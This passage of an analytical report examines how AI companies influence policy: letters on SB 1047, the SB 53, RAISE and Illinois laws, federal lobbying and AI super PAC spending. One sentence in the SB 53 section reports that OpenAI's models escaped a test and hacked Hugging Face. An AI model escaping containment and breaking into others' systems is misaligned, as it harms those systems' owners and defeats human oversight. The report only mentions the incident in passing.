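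The letters from Congress are harder to judge. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, remarking that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills (Lofgren 2024). On 15 August she and other members of California's delegation wrote to Newsom encouraging a veto, which OpenAI called a "rare step". After the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but still saw "substantial problems".

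Companies and associations soon used these letters. OpenAI quoted Lofgren at length, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her in its own veto request. Citing a letter shows only that the company found it useful. To credit a company with organising a letter, a coder would need a draft supplied by the company or a record of the company recruiting signatories. As policymakers, members of Congress also have their own reasons to want AI regulated at the federal level.

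### What the veto can show

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also warned that it could hold back useful innovation.

Newsom's warning about innovation matches nearly every opponent's letter, but the rest of his message resembles those letters less. He rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, a position close to NetChoice's. OpenAI did not raise his objection about model size and cost, and Anthropic had counted the bill's focus on expensive models in its favour.

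Even a perfect match between Newsom's veto message and the companies' letters would be weak evidence of influence. He had warned against over-regulation at a symposium in May, before Meta and OpenAI sent their letters. Lobbyists also choose arguments that they expect a governor to accept, so a match may only mean that they predicted his views correctly. Several organisations made the same points, and readers can't tell from the message which of them, if any, persuaded him.

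The amendments are better evidence. Anthropic had asked for specific changes, some of which then appeared in the bill, and Wiener said publicly that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Because Wiener also mentioned "many others", a coder still cannot credit Anthropic alone.

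### From SB 53 to Illinois

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on new rules. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed the same model.

| Law | Opposed | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, signed September 2025 | Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group; California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet unless amended | Anthropic, September 2025 |
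| RAISE Act, New York, signed December 2025 | Tech:NYC, CCIA and AI Alliance | OpenAI, by its own account in 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois, signed July 2026 | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress | OpenAI, May 2026; Anthropic |

Meta is a member of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said the new bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

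OpenAI's position on SB 53 changed over time. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described this as a request for a free pass. The request is a clear case of policy substitution, unlike signing the code in Europe, because OpenAI proposed the code as an alternative to California's rules.

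A year later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed it. Coders can avoid this dispute by recording each act when it happens and treating the later claim of support as a separate act.

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to add to SB 53, after its models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It wanted the law to require developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the request contradicted the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. In Hillman and Hitt's taxonomy, the request is an information strategy pursued by a single company, as was OpenAI's 2024 letter.

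New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the requirement disappeared during months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement, but the audits start in 2028 and check only whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. The trade associations still called them premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods.

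OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill anyway. In 2024 OpenAI had joined the associations in arguing for federal rules instead of state ones, but it disagreed with them on this bill. One possible reason is that both companies already publish safety frameworks, so an audit may cost them less than it would a competitor without one. Neither company has given this as its motive.

### Is OpenAI's state campaign relational?

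Lehane calls OpenAI's current approach "reverse federalism", in which enough large states pass matching laws to create a national standard without Congress. He told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's success in getting many states to pass similar privacy laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI's state work had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" before Illinois, but that its work there seemed more like a deliberate reset. Calvin has often clashed with the company, which once subpoenaed him, so his account of an improvement carries some weight.

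OpenAI's recent hires suggest that it wants lasting ties with officials. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and daughter of the US Senate's Democratic leader, will cover the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, will cover the Southeast. Because each covers a region, they can keep talking to the same officials after a bill passes or fails. But hiring them only gives OpenAI the means to build relationships, and both started while many states had AI bills pending.

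OpenAI's contacts with Newsom already meet the coding rule for a relational approach, which requires contact with the same policymaker on at least two issues. OpenAI wrote to him about frontier safety in 2025 and about SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots, in August 2026. Altman also tried to speak to him about the chatbot bill that month, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. However, a governor must sign or veto every bill, so two contacts with Newsom could be two separate transactions. For governors, the rule should require contact when no bill is pending. Stronger evidence of a relational approach would be repeated contact with legislators such as Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote SB 1119 and had chaired committees that handled SB 1047.

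Other evidence points to a transactional approach. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 1119, after the legislature had passed them, and Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of them. He also described the state work as something to continue "until Congress acts". If so, the campaign could be one long transaction, carried out in many states at once and aimed at a single federal law. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state laws.

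The record so far suggests that OpenAI's approach to state politics is transactional, with signs of change. Lobbying disclosures and officials' calendars could establish that it is relational if they showed OpenAI's regional staff meeting the same legislators between sessions, or meeting legislators in states with no AI bill. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and contact with his successor before any bill needs a signature would also be evidence of a relational approach. The clearest test would come if Congress passed a national law, because a company with a relational approach would keep its state staff, while one that had wanted only the federal standard would have little reason to.

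## US federal policy: testimony, lobbying and election money

AI companies use all three of Hillman and Hitt's strategies in Washington. The main dispute is over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies that want one set of national rules still need Congress to act.

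### Testimony and written submissions

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licence. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In Hillman and Hitt's taxonomy, both appearances are examples of information strategy by a single company, OpenAI, although the requests were nearly opposite.

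The approach behind Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 is harder to code. Senators called the hearing, so his presence shows their interest as much as his. The rule used for the EU AI Act would still treat the testimony as a sign of a relational approach, because no licensing bill was before the Senate at the time. The rule works better if it leaves out contacts that policymakers ask for.

The White House also asked for comments in early 2025, before it published its AI Action Plan, a list of intended federal policies. The codings below, like the earlier ones, are new. All three submissions are coded as individual acts.

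| Company | Main requests, March 2025 | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI bills for developers that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government; freedom to train models on copyrighted material | Information, policy substitution |
| Google | Preemption of state laws on the most advanced models, with a national framework instead; copyright exceptions | Information, policy substitution |
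| Anthropic | Federal testing of models for national security risks; tighter export controls on chips; more electricity for AI | Information |

The tobacco study by Savell and colleagues classified preemption as legal action. That category fits the 2025 ban, which offered nothing in place of the state laws. But OpenAI and Google each proposed a federal arrangement to replace those laws, and this meets the narrow test for policy substitution.

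*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on about 40 federal proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and only individuals included fewer. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, and other groups cited their own work about as often.

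Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses and government sources at 2.3 times, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited research articles. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms relying on informal sources and associations making the legal case. If so, the choice between individual and collective action also affects what kind of information the regulator receives.

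The study gives little support to the idea that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. However, it counts citations, so it would miss a developer's uncited account of how its own model failed a test, which may be the most useful information in the file. Tran and colleagues also excluded mass-comment campaigns, which a coder would class as constituency building.

### What lobbying reports contain

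Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

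POGO's figures are hard to reconcile with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). POGO found a rise of 23 per cent over the second quarter, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter. Stan gives $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same quarter. That would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia, yet Stan reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. The two counts probably include different filings.

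The number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to research by Cheng and Tanglis cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues.

The lobbying reports list the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the legislators or officials, give the company's position on a bill or divide the spending between issues. A person who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying does not have to register, which can exclude a chief executive who meets senators. The law also exempts public testimony and responses to an agency's published request for comments, so Altman's testimony and the Action Plan submissions are not lobbying contacts. The basic definition of lobbying also excludes advertising aimed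 at voters. But companies may calculate their spending totals by a tax-law method that includes such advertising and state lobbying, so two companies' totals may not be comparable.

The missing names are the biggest problem for a coder judging whether a company's approach is relational. Lobbying spending over time gives an indirect clue. In the first half of 2026 Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The 1999 framework would predict such steady spending, whatever bills are pending, for firms with lasting ties. Over the same period OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million. The increases could be a response to more AI bills, but lobbyists and policy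 experts told the Financial Times that the industry was also building a more permanent presence.

AI companies' hires from government fit the same pattern. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, and linked the hire to the company's move into defence work.

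The evidence of a relational approach is strongest for Microsoft, which has spent steadily and made a hire that was followed by unusual access. Google shows only the steady spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting people with contacts, but a former official's contacts become less useful when the administration changes, and no public record shows how often either company uses these contacts.

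### Who funds the two networks

Election money comes mainly through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

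Public First started months later to counter it. Its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes preemption unless a strong federal standard replaces the state laws, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It backed candidates including Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, who had opposed the attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

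Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates, but Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts are only for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. Under that restriction, the gifts are constituency building. In July, Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026) reported one example of such work, the group's $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards. The gifts can still help with elections indirectly by freeing other donors' money for that purpose.

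### Whose act, and which strategy?

The coding depends heavily on whether an executive's gift counts as the company's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total that companies and individuals gave to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms at more than $180 million. Combining the two is reasonable for measuring an industry, but for a single firm, a coder needs evidence that the company paid or made the decision, as with the letters about SB 1047. By that rule, the Brockmans' $25 million does not count as OpenAI's, and the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to Public First does not count as Anthropic's.

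The opposing argument is that a legislator who faces Leading the Future's advertisements will associate the OpenAI president's donation with OpenAI and will not care that the money was personal. If politics is an exchange, it matters who the policymaker thinks is making the offer. The best solution is to record the donor and the associated firm in separate columns and to publish totals with and without personal gifts. The distinction between personal and company money means less for Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the firm named after them.

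The advertising addresses voters, as constituency building does, but it also spares the candidate the cost of airtime, which makes it a financial incentive. The closeness of the race helps show which classification fits better. In a close race, the buyer is trying to change how people vote, which fits constituency building. A candidate in a safe seat will win anyway, so the buyer can gain little except goodwill, and financial incentive is the better classification. Intercept reporter Matt Sledge suggested in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the goal in safe seats may be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress".

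Attack advertising fits the taxonomy less well, because it offers its target nothing. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The punishment is also a warning to other legislators, and the 1999 taxonomy has no category for threats. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem with a broader category, "incentive shaping", which covers negative incentives as well as gifts.

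A gift to a president's inaugural committee is easier to classify. Campaign Legal Center reports that the AI industry joined other industries in giving millions to President Trump's inaugural committee after he won in 2024. These gifts are financial incentives, because the election was over and the donors could not have been helping a like-minded candidate win it.

### The Bores race and the midterms

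Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in the state's 12th congressional district in June. Sataua gives higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

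Spending then fell sharply. By late October the networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending in the whole cycle had gone to contested general-election races. The next table gives results from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group | Graham lost |
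| Montana 1st district | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
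| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

White puts the South Carolina spending at nearly $4.1 million. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so several of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Most of the other candidates the networks supported were in safe seats, so their victories, like the Republicans' losses, are weak evidence of the money's effect.

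### Does political activity work?

*Mixing Business With Politics* (2011), a meta-analysis by Lux, Crook and Woehr, pooled the results of many earlier studies and found that politically active firms tended to perform better. Hadani, Bonardi and Dahan (2017) pooled 93 US studies and found that corporate political activity had only weak effects on policy.

Both findings can be true. Profitable firms can afford more lobbying, so good performance may lead to political activity rather than result from it. A firm may also win a contract or a narrow exemption that raises its profits without changing the wider policy. Research on federal rules also suggests modest effects. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

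Whether Leading the Future succeeded in the Bores race depends on how success is measured. It wanted Bores to lose, and he did, although Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, so the network may have gained no vote for preemption. If the campaign against Bores made other legislators less willing to sponsor AI bills, that effect would not appear in the election result.

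*Corporate Political Strategies for Widely Salient Issues* (Bonardi and Keim, 2005) argues that when an issue becomes prominent, a politician who sides with a company against many attentive voters risks losing office. Neither campaign money nor a technical report makes up for that risk. Opinion on such issues can spread in cascades, as people adopt a view because many others appear to hold it. Bonardi and Keim therefore advised firms to act early, through the experts, activists and journalists whose views others follow.

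Leading the Future and its allies faced this problem in 2026. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support for Graham against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had avoided contested races because they realised how far public opinion had turned.

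That explanation fits Bonardi and Keim's argument, but the move to safe seats may have another cause. White writes that cryptocurrency super PACs have long backed near-certain winners to build loyalty and improve their success rate. Voters' anger about a nearby data centre also may not extend to preemption or model testing. Few people follow those issues closely, so companies may keep their usual advantage on them even while data centres lose their allies votes.

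### Agenda-setting

In January and February 2024, before either network existed, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, and donations and gifts in only four, though another interviewee expected donations and gifts to become important.

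Agenda-setting means influencing which problems policymakers consider and which solutions seem normal. The interviewees described companies that present regulation as a threat to America's race with China, steer discussion towards the technical details they know best, or choose the measures others use to judge whether a system is safe. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for legislation.

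Agenda-setting fits the 1999 categories poorly because Hillman and Hitt's framework starts with an issue that already affects the firm, while agenda-setting happens earlier and helps determine what the issue will be. It also consists of many acts, some of them not directed at policymakers. A workshop for congressional staff can be coded as an information act. A company's safety policy on its website may influence legislators far more, but the company has offered them nothing and may have written it mainly for its engineers or customers. Coding each act separately would miss most of the effect.

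Withholding information is even harder to record, because a coder who writes one line for each act has no act to enter when a firm doesn't disclose something. In nine interviews, experts mentioned what Wei and colleagues call information management, which usually means withholding facts about AI systems or how companies develop them. One interviewee gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

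The interview counts reflect what this group had noticed and don't measure how much each method achieved. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and the list they showed interviewees may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, that is, turned it to private benefit at the public's expense, but many worried about how much influence industry had.
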